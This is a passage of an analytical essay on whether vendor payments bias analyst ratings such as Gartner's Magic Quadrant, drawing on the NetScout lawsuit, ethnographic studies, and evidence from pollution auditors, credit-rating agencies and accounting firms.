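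That is a strong answer to the charge that Gartner singled out NetScout, but it explains less about why NetScout was labeled a Challenger. The lines between the boxes are fixed, so a vendor can cross one when the whole field moves, even if the order of vendors stays the same. If the line were at 2.8 in the example of the two strategy scores, the vendor would go from Leader at 3.0 to Challenger at 2.6, although nobody had changed either score.

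Kowall's phrase "better control" is also troubling, whatever he meant by it. Gartner had sent vendors its evaluation criteria in September, but he was adjusting the weights in December, when he could already see where each vendor would be placed. Analysts may have good reasons to do this. For example, if a chart puts an obviously weak product among the Leaders, the weights may well be wrong. But an analyst who can see the results while choosing the weights can also, deliberately or not, choose weights that produce the results he expected. That makes the rating less trustworthy even if vendors' spending with Gartner has no influence on it.

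NetScout's own conduct was not especially helpful. It wrote a detailed argument for a higher score on vision. But when Kowall asked for specific changes to the text before a final call, NetScout offered none, and the call never took place. Singhal wrote to Gartner's chief executive and then spoke several times to the firm's ombudsman, Nancy Erskine. He wanted Gartner either to name NetScout the leading vendor or to remove it from the report, and threatened to sue if Gartner did neither.

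Gartner published anyway. This is evidence that it could resist pressure from a vendor, but it doesn't show that Gartner could resist one that was spending heavily on consulting. More than 4,000 of Gartner's subscribers viewed the report. Vendors also bought online reprints, which drew about 18,700 views, and 2,000 paper copies. Much of the chart's exposure therefore came through companies that had paid to circulate it.

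### The missing correlation

NetScout hired an expert to support its pay-to-play claim by comparing vendors' spending on Gartner's consulting with their rankings in the 2014 chart. He found a correlation, but only because he had left out the two vendors that spent the most, both of which ranked about level with NetScout or below it.

Invented figures for six vendors show how much difference this can make. Spending is in thousands of dollars, and a higher score is better.

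| Vendor | Spending | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 |
| B | 20 | 3 |
| C | 30 | 4 |
| D | 40 | 5 |
| E | 90 | 3 |
| F | 100 | 2 |

A correlation coefficient measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. It runs from −1, when one falls steadily as the other rises, to 1, when they rise steadily together, and a value near 0 means little straight-line relationship. For all six vendors the coefficient is about −0.22, which suggests that spending more did not raise a vendor's score. Without E and F it is exactly 1.00, and each extra $10,000 appears to raise the score by one point.

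Someone analyzing the data can sometimes have a good reason to drop a vendor, for example because a payment might be a typing error, but the reason must apply regardless of the vendor's score. E and F are also the most informative vendors in the table because they spent the most, and if money buys ratings, the effect should be easiest to see among the biggest spenders.

NetScout's expert left the two biggest spenders out of his analysis of the disputed Magic Quadrant and defended his conclusion by pointing out that they had ranked higher in others. A large vendor may sell products in many markets, and its spending with Gartner could buy favour in some and not others. But testing that idea would mean comparing all the vendors across all the relevant charts. The justices agreed with the trial court that excluding the two vendors was "manipulation of evidence" and did not create a factual dispute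 for a jury to decide.

The failure of the expert's analysis doesn't prove that money had no effect. Suppose E and F in the table deserved scores of 2 and 1, and their spending raised each by a point. Gartner would have favoured its two largest clients, yet the correlation across all six vendors would still be −0.22. Without an independent measure of product quality, the method can't detect favouritism towards a big client with a poor product.

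NetScout also had limited access to evidence about its competitors, because the trial court had barred it from seeking material on Gartner's relationships with other companies, their payments and how Gartner treated them. If Kowall had emailed a colleague about keeping another vendor happy, NetScout might never have seen it.

This restriction matters less than it first appears to, though. The Connecticut Supreme Court noted in a footnote that NetScout acknowledged having the total amounts other vendors had paid for consulting, as well as the two biggest spenders' positions in other charts. NetScout didn't challenge the restriction on appeal or explain what more it needed to establish a correlation. The bar on discovery is a reason not to treat the case as a full investigation of Gartner, but it doesn't excuse the expert's decision to drop two vendors for which he had figures.

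### What the Connecticut court decided

The trial judge had considered some of Gartner's statements factual, including its description of Challengers as vendors "struggling to deal with new technical demands". NetScout still lost in his court because he classed it as a limited-purpose public figure, roughly a company that has become prominent in a public debate. It therefore had to prove "actual malice", meaning that Gartner knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

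The justices decided the case on simpler grounds, holding that all the statements were opinions. Gartner's report carried a notice that its contents "should not be construed as statements of fact". Such a notice isn't enough by itself, but the justices also found the language too vague to verify. For example, Gartner had warned buyers that NetScout had a "limited ability" to expand into other kinds of software, and that offering only hardware limited its ability to meet new demand. One can check whether a company sells only hardware, but the justices focused on the words "limited" and "limits", which they considered matters of judgement.

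NetScout also argued that Gartner falsely advertised its research as objective and unbiased. The justices replied that this claim was about Gartner, not NetScout, so it couldn't defame NetScout. Whether a speaker is biased also doesn't determine whether a statement is fact or opinion.

They also compared claims of objectivity with puffery, the legal term for boasts too vague for a reasonable customer to rely on or for anyone to prove false. A café that advertises the best coffee in town is puffing, but a laboratory could check its claim that the coffee contains no additives.

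The court found that NetScout lacked evidence that a jury could use to find Gartner's claims false, and it likened those claims to the kind of statement on which people don't reasonably rely. It did not hold that Gartner's research was independent or objective. Yet Gartner (2020) announced afterwards that the case had "affirmed the independence and objectivity of our research", and that customers could rely on its methods to be "completely objective and independent". Gartner (2017) had been closer to the real dispute after winning in the trial court, when it denied that it was "pay for play" and said that influence over its research had never been for sale.

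The ruling still counts somewhat in Gartner's favor. NetScout needed only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to think its accusation more likely true than not, and it had not produced that after more than five years of litigation. The case exposed a serious conflict of interest, since analysts had a stake in selling advice to the companies they rated, but the record does not support the claim that it exposed a pay-to-play scheme.

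The justices gave Gartner credit for disclosing part of this conflict. They reasoned that readers could put its claims of objectivity in context because it publicly acknowledged that some of the vendors it rated bought consulting services. But a general disclosure doesn't help people using the chart much, because they still can't tell which vendors are clients.

### Why a different plaintiff might do better

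In another footnote, the Connecticut Supreme Court limited its conclusion about Gartner's claims of objectivity to the case before it, a defamation suit by a vendor unhappy with its rating. The court said that other claims by a plaintiff in a different position "may fare differently".

The justices pointed to cases about credit-rating agencies, which sell opinions on whether borrowers will repay their debts. In one case, investors had accused agencies of issuing ratings they knew to be unreliable because honest ones would have cost them money. The judge accepted that stating an opinion one doesn't hold could mislead the people who rely on it. Misrepresentation suits like this are also brought by the customer who was misinformed, rather than by a vendor objecting to what somebody told its customers, as in a defamation suit.

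A company that bought bad software because of a Magic Quadrant might therefore have a better claim than NetScout did. It would still have to show that it relied on Gartner's assurances and lost money as a result. That would be difficult if it had talked to other customers, watched demonstrations and negotiated its own contract, as most large buyers do. The Connecticut justices also described buyers in this market as sophisticated people who understand that ratings are subjective.

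They doubted that the law on financial ratings should apply to product ratings at all. In their view, a security rating is a prediction that people widely expect to be made with standardised, highly technical mathematics, while a product rating is a comment on something that already exists, which people generally understand to be subjective.

The distinction makes sense for restaurants but is less convincing for the Magic Quadrant. Its vision axis depends partly on predictions about the market, and a Gartner vice president had promoted the chart's "rigorous mathematical model". Credit-rating agencies also use judgement, and courts have often treated their ratings as opinion too. The difference seems to be one of degree, and a future court might draw the line elsewhere.

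Connecticut's case against the rating agency Moody's shows how a government can succeed where a rated company would struggle. The state sued in 2010, alleging that Moody's had let its desire for investment banks' fees influence its analysis while telling the public it was independent and objective. In 2012 a Connecticut judge held that the state could try to disprove Moody's claim that it had specific policies and procedures protecting its independence. By the same reasoning, a definite promise such as Gartner's ban on analysts owning shares in companies they cover should be easier to test in court than a general claim of objectivity.

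Moody's later settled with the federal government, 21 states and the District of Columbia, in an agreement that also ended Connecticut's suit (Department of Justice, *Justice Department and State Partners Secure Nearly $864 Million Settlement*). Connecticut said its lawyers had developed the legal theory behind the case (Connecticut Office of the Attorney General, *Attorney General Jepsen Leads Multistate Coalition in $863M State-Federal Settlement with Moody's*). The agreement was not a verdict, and it covered Moody's role in rating mortgage-backed investments before the financial crisis, where the losses were far larger than a bad software purchase could cause. Still, the settlement shows that claims of objectivity can be expensive when the plaintiff represents the people who relied on them.

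Raters that test products may also be easier for the rated party to sue, because test results can be checked. In February 2017 NSS Labs, a company that tested security software, published a poor grade for CrowdStrike's Falcon product. CrowdStrike sued, alleging that the tests were incomplete and that NSS Labs had obtained the software illegally. Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* (2019) reported that the lab retracted its results as part of a settlement. The case is an imperfect comparison with NetScout's because it also involved a dispute over how the lab got the software, and the settlement terms are secret. Still, it is possible to show that a lab was wrong about whether a product blocked an attack, but not that Gartner was wrong about a vendor's "completeness of vision".

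Third-party AI evaluators are closer to NSS Labs in this respect. If an evaluator reports that a model completed 40 of 100 tasks, the developer can rerun the tasks and dispute the count. That makes errors easier to correct, but it may also let a developer with more money and lawyers than the evaluator contest an unwelcome result.

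## What fieldwork and insiders say about influence

The NetScout emails came out of a bitter dispute, so they may not show how analysts normally produce a rating. In *The Sociology of a Market Analysis Tool*, Pollock and Williams of the University of Edinburgh followed one Magic Quadrant for a year in more ordinary circumstances. They describe analyst firms as highly guarded. When they asked a senior Gartner analyst how the firm made the chart, he said little more than that it took months of careful research.

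They therefore studied the people around the chart. They interviewed vendors and buyers, and Pollock talked to analysts at industry conferences. An IT manager they call Sergio let them read his email for a year, including hundreds of messages he exchanged with Gartner analysts and a vendor. This method is good at showing what outsiders told the analyst, but it can't show how he turned that into scores.

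The marketing director of one vendor in the study, which was consistently a Leader, said that answering Gartner's questionnaire took about 50 pages, from product strategy down to software architecture. Gartner has since been cutting its questions, but work like this favours vendors with staff to spare, whether or not they pay Gartner.

The analyst covering the market, whom Pollock and Williams call Bob, also kept in touch with a network of vendors' customers, mostly by phone and in chats at conferences. The network was selective. An IT director at a large American organisation said the Gartner analyst for his sector had never called or visited him, even though he had until recently been president of a user group for one of the vendors, "SoftCo". He disliked the analyst and thought him too negative about SoftCo. Gartner doesn't name the customers it consults, so a buyer can't tell whether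 an analyst has talked mainly to satisfied or dissatisfied ones.

### How one customer used the rating

Sergio's organisation was installing a customer-management system from SoftCo, and the project had begun to flounder. He had recently become a Gartner client and spoke to Bob about every two weeks. Bob had doubts about SoftCo's ability to execute and was watching a few customers' projects, including Sergio's, for evidence. Sergio made sure SoftCo's executives knew this. SoftCo then sent him what he described to a colleague as "highly competent resources".

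But Sergio now had a reason to mislead the analyst. He feared that a poor rating would make SoftCo invest less in software for his sector, so he pushed for a launch on October 10 even though he knew the testing would be inadequate. His team missed the date, launched soon afterwards with many problems unresolved, and had to shut the system down for several days. Sergio told Bob that the project was going "really well" and that he had delayed the launch to allow thorough testing.

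It made little difference. When Sergio defended SoftCo at a conference, Bob replied that at one time the company had ten people writing software for the sector, while its smallest American competitors had 50 or 60, and Sergio gave way. In the next Magic Quadrant, SoftCo rose slightly on ability to execute, which the researchers checked with a ruler, but it did not overtake any other company.

Pollock and Williams take Bob's resistance as a sign that the ratings contain defensible knowledge and are not arbitrary. That seems fair for this chart, though the episode involves only one analyst in one market. It also shows that vendors' money isn't the only threat to a rating. Sergio was a buyer, and SoftCo didn't pay him to hide the problems, so a ban on vendor revenue would not have stopped him.

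### Why buyers use a chart they distrust

The buyers in the study were wary of the Magic Quadrant and joked that it might be flawed. In one message, Sergio warned a SoftCo executive that IT directors would certainly know about Gartner's comments, but said that customers might not agree with them. In *Why IT Vendors Should Take Industry Analysts (More) Seriously*, Pollock describes the research as "used but not believed".

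This can be rational even if nobody involved thinks the rating is accurate. Sergio could use the rating to pressure SoftCo because SoftCo cared about it, and SoftCo cared because other buyers would see it.

The finding weakens a common defence of the analyst firms. David Rossiter, a co-founder of IIAR, a trade body for people who manage vendors' relations with analysts, argues that if Gartner were caught compromising its advice to favour vendors, its buyers would leave very quickly. Buyers might well leave after a proven scandal, but if they keep using ratings they already suspect, a firm is less likely to lose them over milder or less visible bias.

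Respondents to a survey described in King's *Breaking Down the Analyst Value Survey* were similarly cautious. They gave analyst firms an average of 3.3 out of 5 for independence from their commercial relationships and rated smaller niche firms as the most independent. These scores measure reputation, and a small firm may have a good reputation partly because few people have examined its accounts.

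### From payment to score

Most insiders deny that a vendor can buy a position on the chart, but many say it can buy time with the analyst. Payment could then raise a rating indirectly, by giving the vendor more contact with the analyst, who comes to understand its case better and scores it higher. The evidence is weaker for the later steps in this sequence.

Nobody seriously disputes that vendors who pay get more contact with analysts. Gartner (2009) said access to analysts was the main reason vendors bought its services. Rossiter, who had worked in the business for 15 years, estimated that a vendor could brief an analyst perhaps four times a year without paying, while a client could talk to one every week or so. Four 45-minute briefings come to three hours a year, and weekly calls would come to 26 hours, assuming half an hour each.

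There is also decent evidence that contact makes an analyst more familiar with a vendor, mainly from *Conforming or transforming?* (2018). For that paper, Pollock, D'Adderio and colleagues observed about 300 hours of meetings and interviewed more than 60 people at analyst firms, vendors and the agencies that advise vendors. One former analyst told them that analysts often read their email during a vendor's presentation and could miss its main selling point. Vendors therefore plan repeated "touches", such as briefings, paid advisory days and dinners with executives. One consultant cited a marketing rule of thumb that people act on a message only after hearing it seven or eight times, but this is not a finding about analysts.

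Vendors also study the analysts. Rossiter advises clients to find out what an analyst considers important and then present their company in those terms. Pollock and colleagues saw profiles that vendors kept of individual analysts, covering their careers and their attitudes to the company.

Evidence that familiarity raises scores is much thinner. The best example in the 2018 study comes from an interviewee at a public relations firm. A company he worked for had been left out of a Magic Quadrant, so he used paid inquiries to find out what the analyst didn't know or had misunderstood about it, then "filled those gaps". When the chart came out, the company was in the top right-hand corner.

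The man telling this story made his living from this kind of work. There was no similar company that had skipped the inquiries to compare against, so the product might have earned the position anyway. In Sergio's case, a year of frequent contact barely moved SoftCo, which was also talking to Bob directly.

The researchers were also close to the people they studied. They got much of their access through IIAR, Pollock was invited to stand for its board, and one of the paper's four authors gave IIAR as his affiliation. This closeness got them into meetings that outsiders rarely see, but it may also have led them to hear more about analyst relations work that succeeded than about work that failed.

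Still, the last step is plausible even if every analyst is honest. Suppose two products each have ten real strengths. The analyst talks to the first vendor every week and knows nine of its product's strengths. He has had only four briefings from the second vendor and knows six. He will probably rate the first product higher and sincerely believe that money played no part. More contact could also hurt a vendor, since an analyst who knows a product well is more likely to discover its faults.

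Contact may also affect which markets get a chart. The same interviewee said he had helped persuade Gartner to create a new Magic Quadrant by showing that the market had enough vendors and revenue to qualify. Pollock and colleagues note that influence on this scale took experience and a large budget, and that attempts to improve a position on an existing chart were much more common.

IIAR's *Debunking five analyst relations myths* (2018) expresses both halves of the insiders' view. It insists that Gartner's analysts don't care how much a vendor spends, but then recommends buying a subscription and admits that this is a contradiction.

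### What analysts say about their own incentives

Rich Mogull, an analyst who spent seven years at Gartner and later worked at the security research firm Securosis, gives the best defence of his former colleagues. In *The Gartner Tax and Magic Quadrants* (2013), he says that Gartner kept analysts completely separate from the financial side and that their pay didn't depend on what a vendor spent. He never saw a manager ask for a change to a Magic Quadrant because a client had spent more. He writes that many analysts disliked vendors so much that they were more likely to lower a rating if a vendor tried to use its spending as leverage.

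A serving Gartner analyst made the same point a year earlier in CloudPundit's *Vendors, Magic Quadrants, and client status* (2012). The analyst wrote that analysts would probably laugh at a vendor that tried to pressure them, and that a salesperson who kept pleading for a client risked a complaint to the ombudsman. Pressure could also backfire, because an analyst anxious to look impartial might examine anything positive about that vendor more closely. The analyst addressed the post partly to Gartner's own salespeople, which suggests that some had been pleading for clients.

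Hostility to vendors gives some protection against pay to play, but it doesn't make a rating accurate. An analyst who marks a product down because the vendor was pushy has still let something other than the product affect the score.

Mogull's account is more credible because it includes details that embarrass Gartner. He says that until about 2001, analysts earned extra for taking part in strategy days with vendors, which nearly doubled some salaries. He says a few analysts "effectively used blackmail" to make vendors buy more days. This is an insider's testimony that a pay rule affected how analysts treated vendors, though he doesn't say that the analysts changed any ratings. He also thinks the extra contact that clients get can subtly influence an analyst over time. He later warned vendors not to schedule strategy days close to an evaluation because it could look like cheating.

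Mogull's description of analysts' pay seems to conflict with the NetScout record, in which appraisals depended partly on revenue, but both could be true. Mogull had left by 2007 and the NetScout emails date from 2013, so Gartner may have changed its system in between. The court was also describing analysts who marketed and delivered paid advice, and Mogull may not have had the same duties. And he denied only that an analyst's pay rose with a particular vendor's spending. An appraisal that counts an analyst's total revenue still creates an incentive, though a weaker one.

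Williams and Pollock (2015), in *Industry Analysts*, quote a Gartner analyst who described the appraisal differently: "we get rated on how well the client is happy with our advice". They explain that Gartner usually reserves the word "client" for technology buyers. If the analyst meant only buyers, the appraisal rewards analysts for serving the people who rely on the ratings. If it also counts vendors' satisfaction with the advice they buy, analysts have a reason to keep vendors happy.

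### Firms that limit or refuse vendors' money

Some analyst firms have tried to reduce the conflict by limiting how much of their revenue comes from vendors. Burton Group, which Gartner later bought, reportedly capped that share at 20%. The figure comes from a reader's comment under Pollock's article, which is weak evidence that the cap existed and doesn't show how well it worked. Vendors account for about a quarter of Gartner's contract value, which is not far above that cap.

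An overall cap also allows one vendor to supply most of the permitted money. The president of AMR Research, another analyst firm, described a different safeguard to CIO's *Under Influence*. He said no vendor provided even 1% of his firm's revenue, so none had enough weight to sway his analysts. Keeping each vendor's share small protects a firm from threats by a single vendor, but the firm may still be reluctant to upset vendors as a group.

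Real Story Group takes no work from vendors, though it lets them check facts in its evaluations. Its *The Myth of Technology Analyst Independence* accepts that vendors typically can't buy their way into ratings charts, but says that clients get access that they can use to lobby for a better placement. It also argues that analysts who helped design a vendor's strategy will rarely criticise the result, because they would be calling their "own children ugly".

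This is a reasonable worry about advisory work, but Real Story Group markets itself to buyers as independent, so it benefits when they distrust its larger rivals. Some of its claims also go too far. It says advice to vendors can make up half or more of an analyst firm's revenue, which may be true of some firms but is far from true of Gartner. It also says big firms are slow to notice when an important client's product is declining, but it gives only examples, not a systematic comparison.

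Mark Smith, the chief executive of another competitor, Ventana Research, makes the more serious accusation that some of the largest vendors have made analyst firms sign contracts letting the vendors edit and approve research about them before publication. He says firms that refuse get less access to the vendors' executives. Smith had worked at the analyst firm META Group and at two large vendors, so he may well have seen such contracts, but he names no vendor or analyst firm that signed one.

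The evidence that vendors ration access is better. Pollock and colleagues found that vendors commonly sorted analyst firms into tiers and gave the top tier more attention. One analyst described a briefing where the vendor had reserved the whole front row for Gartner, including for analysts who didn't cover the company. A small firm that refuses vendors' money can still depend on them for information.

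Rossiter estimates that more than 90% of analyst firms would disappear if none could take money from vendors, leaving Gartner even more dominant. He works for vendors and doesn't show how he reached that figure, but he is probably right that many small firms couldn't survive on buyers' subscriptions alone.

### The missing statistical study

No published study appears to have tested whether vendors that pay an analyst firm, or pay it more, get better ratings than equally good vendors that don't. The closest attempt is the failed analysis by NetScout's expert.

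The main obstacle is secrecy about who pays and how much. In *Credibility Of Analysts*, Greenemeier and McDougall (2006) questioned the millions that analyst firms earned from the companies they monitored. Jonathan Schwartz, an executive at Sun Microsystems, then suggested that the firms disclose this revenue. Tim Bray recounts the episode in *Meta Gartner* (2006).

Even a list of clients' names might not be enough. In 2009 Gartner's ombudsman said that most vendors in Magic Quadrants were usually clients "in one way or another", which could mean anything from exhibiting at a conference to regular calls with analysts. If 12 of the 15 vendors on a chart are clients, moving one of the other three into the Leaders box raises the share of non-clients there by 33 percentage points. Researchers would need many charts, along with figures for what each vendor bought and how often it talked to the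 analysts.

They would also have trouble interpreting the ratings. Influencer Relations' *Improving your Magic Quadrant position* reports a former Gartner vice president's observation that the chart comes without numbers for the weights or the individual scores. A researcher can measure a dot's position, as Pollock and Williams did, but can't tell whether it moved because of the product or a softer factor, such as the vendor's marketing strategy.

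ZL Technologies' rise in Gartner's ratings is hard to explain without these figures. Gartner had rated ZL a Niche Player for years when ZL lost its appeal in May 2011. Gartner moved it up to Visionary that December and to Leader by late 2013. CMSWire's *How Vendors Learn to Play the Gartner Game* concluded that ZL had worked out how to play the game, but acknowledged that nobody knew what, if anything, it was spending on Gartner's consulting. ZL may have bought advice, improved its software or done both.

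## What experiments and statistics from other markets show

Nobody has run a controlled test of whether payment changes an analyst firm's ratings, so the best evidence comes from other markets. Researchers have studied pollution auditors, credit-rating agencies and accountants, whose work they can check against, for example, a second measurement at the same factory or another agency's rating of the same company.

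### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The only large field experiment took place in Gujarat, India, where factories likely to pollute heavily must send the state regulator a yearly audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

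The old system had strict rules on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, would have cost around 40,000 rupees. At the lower price, many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

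The experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions during 2009 and 2010. About half, chosen at random, moved to a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so a plant could neither shop for a lenient auditor nor dismiss a strict one.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees per plant, whatever the audit found.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to back-check a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These colleges did not compete for the same audits.
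4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The accuracy bonus was a kind of contingent payment, but it didn't depend on whether the plant passed. An auditor earned as much for correctly reporting a dirty plant as for correctly reporting a clean one.

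Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants still under the old system, without warning their auditors. Auditors reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust from boiler chimneys), but the back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Most of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious.

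| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check particulate readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Auditors' pass rate minus back-checkers' pass rate, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system eliminated about 80% of the false passes. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a pass for a plant under the new one, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the drop.

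More honest audits also led factories to pollute less. About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower at plants under the new system. The reduction came mostly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator was much more likely to punish severe violations. When its own inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities more than 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% for readings less than one and a half times the limit.

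The estimate for emissions is less certain than the one for false reports, because it depends a good deal on a few very dirty plants under the old system. It falls to 0.11 standard deviations if the most extreme 1% of readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues argue that those readings were genuine, because the same plants had polluted heavily before.

### Why the Gujarat reforms are hard to separate

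Every plant in the new system got the whole package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. The researchers had too few plants to test the parts one at a time.

They also argue that some parts wouldn't work well alone. If a central pool paid the auditor but the plant still chose who got the job, auditors would still profit from a reputation for leniency. Random assignment removes that incentive, but a plant can still bribe an auditor it didn't choose. An auditor who gets a higher fee but whose work isn't checked can keep the money and continue inventing readings.

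Auditors had been reporting steadily lower pollution at plants in the new system, but their readings jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the accuracy bonus began. That suggests the bonus helped, but it started for all these auditors at the same time, so something else that changed at the start of the year could have contributed. Tentative evidence also suggests that back-checks worked without the other reforms. Under the old system, auditors reported more accurately if one of their plants had recently had a back-check, presumably because they realised it could happen again.

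A back-check also needs something that two people can measure in the same way. The colleges used the same equipment and procedures as the auditors, so a large, one-sided gap between the two sets of readings was good evidence of false reporting. Nobody could check a Magic Quadrant score for vision in this way.

The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. Around 30% of the plants filed no audit in a given year, although the share was similar under both systems. Gujarat's audit market was also unusually corrupt, so the 80% cut in false reports there doesn't mean the same reforms would remove 80% of the bias in a market where most raters do honest work.

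The state was persuaded to continue, and in 2015 it began using software to assign auditors at random across Gujarat, with factories paying a fixed price, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. All four researchers belong to J-PAL, a research network. Its account gives no figures on the accuracy of audits since then, but it does show that a government can run such a system outside an experiment.

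### What happened when bond issuers started paying

Many of Gujarat's auditors seem to have made up numbers. Credit-rating agencies are more like analyst firms, because their staff study a company and then make a judgement. The agencies also changed who pays them, so researchers could compare the periods before and after the change.

Credit rating agencies used to charge investors to read their ratings. Moody's began charging issuers, the companies that sell the bonds, in 1970. Its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. For about four years, Moody's charged issuers and S&P did not, while both rated many of the same bonds.

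Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used this gap to study corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P switched in 1974, it rated the same bond lower than Moody's on average. Afterwards S&P's ratings rose until the two agencies no longer differed. The comparison with Moody's helps rule out the explanation that companies had become safer, because then both agencies should have raised their ratings and the difference would have remained.

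The average increase was about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. That was enough to lower the interest rate on a typical bond by about 0.1 percentage points, which Jiang and colleagues estimate saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974. A small bias can therefore be valuable to the rated party even if most readers never notice it.

S&P's ratings rose only for bonds likely to bring in higher fees and for bonds of lower credit quality, whose issuers had more reason to want a better rating. This supports the idea that money influenced the ratings, because a general change in S&P's methods would probably have affected other bonds too.

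But higher ratings aren't necessarily worse ones. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examines the same switch and reaches a much more favorable conclusion. It argues that an issuer with a contract will share more private information with the agency, which can then judge the issuer better. On this account, S&P had been too harsh before 1974 because it knew too little. The paper found that agencies paid by issuers became better at predicting defaults than they had been, and predicted them earlier, relative to agencies paid by investors. When they gave higher ratings, the companies also went on to earn higher profits.

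Insiders say something similar about Gartner, where a paying vendor gets more time to explain its product. A fee could make a rater both better informed and more lenient. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the higher ratings came from the conflict of interest, but that goes a little beyond their evidence, which shows that S&P's ratings moved towards Moody's but not which agency had been right.

Being paid by investors doesn't guarantee better ratings either. *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) found that S&P, which issuers pay, was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, which investors pay. Fitch, which issuers also pay, was less strict than Egan-Jones and no more accurate. These agencies also differ in size, staff and methods, so the comparison is weak evidence of what would happen if one of them changed its business model. It does suggest that a buyer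 who chose a rater only by who pays it could end up with a worse one.

### Auditors who also sell consulting

Issuers pay rating agencies for the rating itself. Gartner's sale of advice to vendors is more like an accounting firm auditing a company's books for investors while also selling the company tax advice or consulting.

US companies began reporting how much they paid their auditors for consulting in 2001, and researchers soon used the figures to look for bias. Some looked at going-concern opinions, in which an auditor warns of substantial doubt that a client can stay in business over the next year. Companies dread this warning because it can scare off lenders and customers. If consulting fees make auditors less willing to give it, clients that pay their auditors more for consulting should get fewer warnings than equally shaky clients that pay less.

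DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, found no significant link between auditors' going-concern warnings and their fees, whether for consulting and other non-audit services, for audits, or in total. The result held when they changed their statistical methods.

Later studies of other samples found similar results. *Audit fees, nonaudit fees, and auditor reporting on stressed companies* studied manufacturers in financial trouble and again found no significant link between non-audit fees and warnings. Companies that paid higher audit fees received more warnings, perhaps because a troubled client takes longer to audit. *Auditor Fees and Going-Concern Reporting Decisions on Bankrupt Companies* covered 203 companies that went bankrupt between 2002 and 2013 and also found no significant relationship. Bankrupt companies make a good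 test because, with hindsight, a warning would have been justified.

DeFond and colleagues thought their result was consistent with market pressures keeping auditors honest. That makes sense for this type of opinion, because an auditor that stays silent shortly before a client collapses can expect lawsuits and bad publicity, which could cost far more than the client's consulting fees. Gartner has less to fear from a generous rating, since ranking a Challenger as a Leader is unlikely to bankrupt anyone, and courts have treated its placements as opinion.

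Other measures of audit quality were less reassuring. In filings from the first half of 2001, companies that bought more non-audit services from their auditors were more likely to meet or narrowly beat the profits that stock analysts had forecast. They also had larger discretionary accruals, which are accounting adjustments that depend heavily on managers' judgement. For example, if analysts expect a profit of 50 cents a share and a company is heading for 49, its managers can reach 50 by slightly lowering their estimate of how many customers will fail to pay their bills. The auditor then has to decide whether to object.

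These results don't necessarily contradict the ones on going-concern opinions. An auditor might refuse to hide a looming bankruptcy but give in to a client over one cent of profit, where several answers are defensible and nobody is likely to sue. The scores behind a Magic Quadrant seem more like the judgement about profit. The evidence on profit targets is only a correlation, though, and it wasn't consistent across all the targets tested. Ambitious, fast-growing companies might both buy more consulting and push harder to meet forecasts, even if their auditors treated every client alike.

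Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, before researchers had settled the question. The Act followed the collapse of Enron, an energy company whose auditor had also sold it consulting. It barred auditors from selling their audit clients several other services, including bookkeeping and the design of financial information systems. Auditors could still sell tax advice if the client's audit committee approved it. The Act also set up a body that decides who may audit public companies and can investigate and fine auditors.

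The law restricted what else auditors could sell, but companies still choose and pay their own auditors. Three former heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, though Congress didn't adopt the idea.

### Rating agencies that also sell consulting

US lawmakers have been less strict with credit-rating agencies. The agencies can't rate a financial product they helped to design, but they can sell many other services to the companies they rate. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* reports that Moody's earned $1.2 billion from its non-rating division in 2015, compared with $2.3 billion from ratings. Not all of the $1.2 billion came from companies that Moody's rated.

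India has better data on these payments because its regulator has required credit rating agencies since 2010 to disclose which rated companies buy other services from them. *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest* (Baghai and Becker, 2018) uses these disclosures to study 7,083 companies between 2010 and 2015, of which 473 bought such services. The study is about as close as published research gets to testing whether buying advice from Gartner improves a vendor's rating.

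Paying companies had ratings about three notches higher than other companies, even after allowing for industry. (A notch is one step on the scale, such as from AA to AA+.) This gap may overstate the effect of paying, because companies that were already strong were much more likely to buy consulting. About 31% of companies with the top rating bought it, compared with under 1% of those below investment grade, the minimum rating that many investors require.

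To get around this, Baghai and Becker compared ratings of the same company in the same year by different agencies. Agencies that sold the company consulting rated it about 0.3 notches higher than agencies that didn't. Most of the original gap therefore reflected which companies bought consulting. The remaining effect still mattered, and it was larger for companies that paid more and for companies near important rating thresholds, such as investment grade.

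The payments were modest, with half of those of known value below about 520,000 rupees, or very roughly $10,000. The agencies also provided consulting through separate subsidiaries, with firewalls meant to shield raters from commercial interests. Gartner had less separation in the NetScout case, where the same analysts sold advice and worked on the chart.

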